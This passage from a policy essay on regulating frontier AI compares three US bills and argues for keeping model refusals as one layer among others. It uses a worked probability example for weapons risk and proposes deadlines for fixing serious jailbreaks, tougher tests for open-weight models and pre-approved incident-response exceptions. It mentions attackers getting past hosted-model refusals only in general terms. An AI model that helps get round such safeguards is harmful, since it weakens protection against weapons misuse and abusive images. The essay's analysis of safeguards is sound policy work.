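The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation. That would ease the free-speech objection, but it would leave song lyrics, personal data and most sexual images to other laws. The framework's liability rules are even narrower, covering AI for high-risk military and intelligence work and penalising companies that hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems.

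Three bills before Congress contain parts of the same idea. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make models meet federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but independent organisations would do the testing.
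- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR's approval requirement would face the free-speech objection most directly. SAFE has a timing problem because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If China's AI industry stays seven or eight months behind America's, its models will have passed today's best American ones long before then. The White House is moving faster on audits and has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

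In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, could gain testing work from such a law. That is a reason to let someone other than the testers decide how much testing the law requires, though it doesn't weaken the case for outside checks.

### Why keep refusal conditions at all?

A refusal comes before the harm, applies to users nobody has vetted, and works at a scale no team of examiners could match. For some outputs, it is also the last chance to prevent the harm. A sexual image of a real person, for example, does its damage as soon as somebody shares it. A biological attack, by contrast, requires materials, equipment and skill, so other checks may stop it after a model has given advice.

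For weapons, refusals add the most protection when other checks follow them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a hosted model's refusals and a 20% chance of getting a dangerous DNA order past a supplier. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 2%. If an open-weight model gives the same help without refusing, only the supplier's check remains and the chance is 20%. The refusals therefore cut the risk tenfold, but only while the hosted model can give help that the open-weight model can't. This is a good reason to apply the strictest conditions to the newest models and relax them as those models' abilities become common.

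Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends a similar combination of risk-based identity checks, layered safeguards, mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and preparation for when safeguards fail. Microsoft can afford these measures more easily than a small competitor can, so a legislator might reasonably limit the most expensive duties to the most dangerous models.

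The law in such a system wouldn't have to demand that a model never produce a forbidden output, because it wouldn't rely on refusals alone. It could require a hosted model to pass a test by outsiders before release, and the company to fix serious jailbreaks by a deadline that depends on the danger. An open-weight model would have to pass a harder test, because its publisher can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

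The condition would also have to allow quick exceptions for some users. Hugging Face needed help during a break-in, when a week-long vetting process would have been useless. Developers could approve incident response teams in advance, as hospitals do with doctors who may need controlled drugs at night, and check afterwards how the teams used the model.
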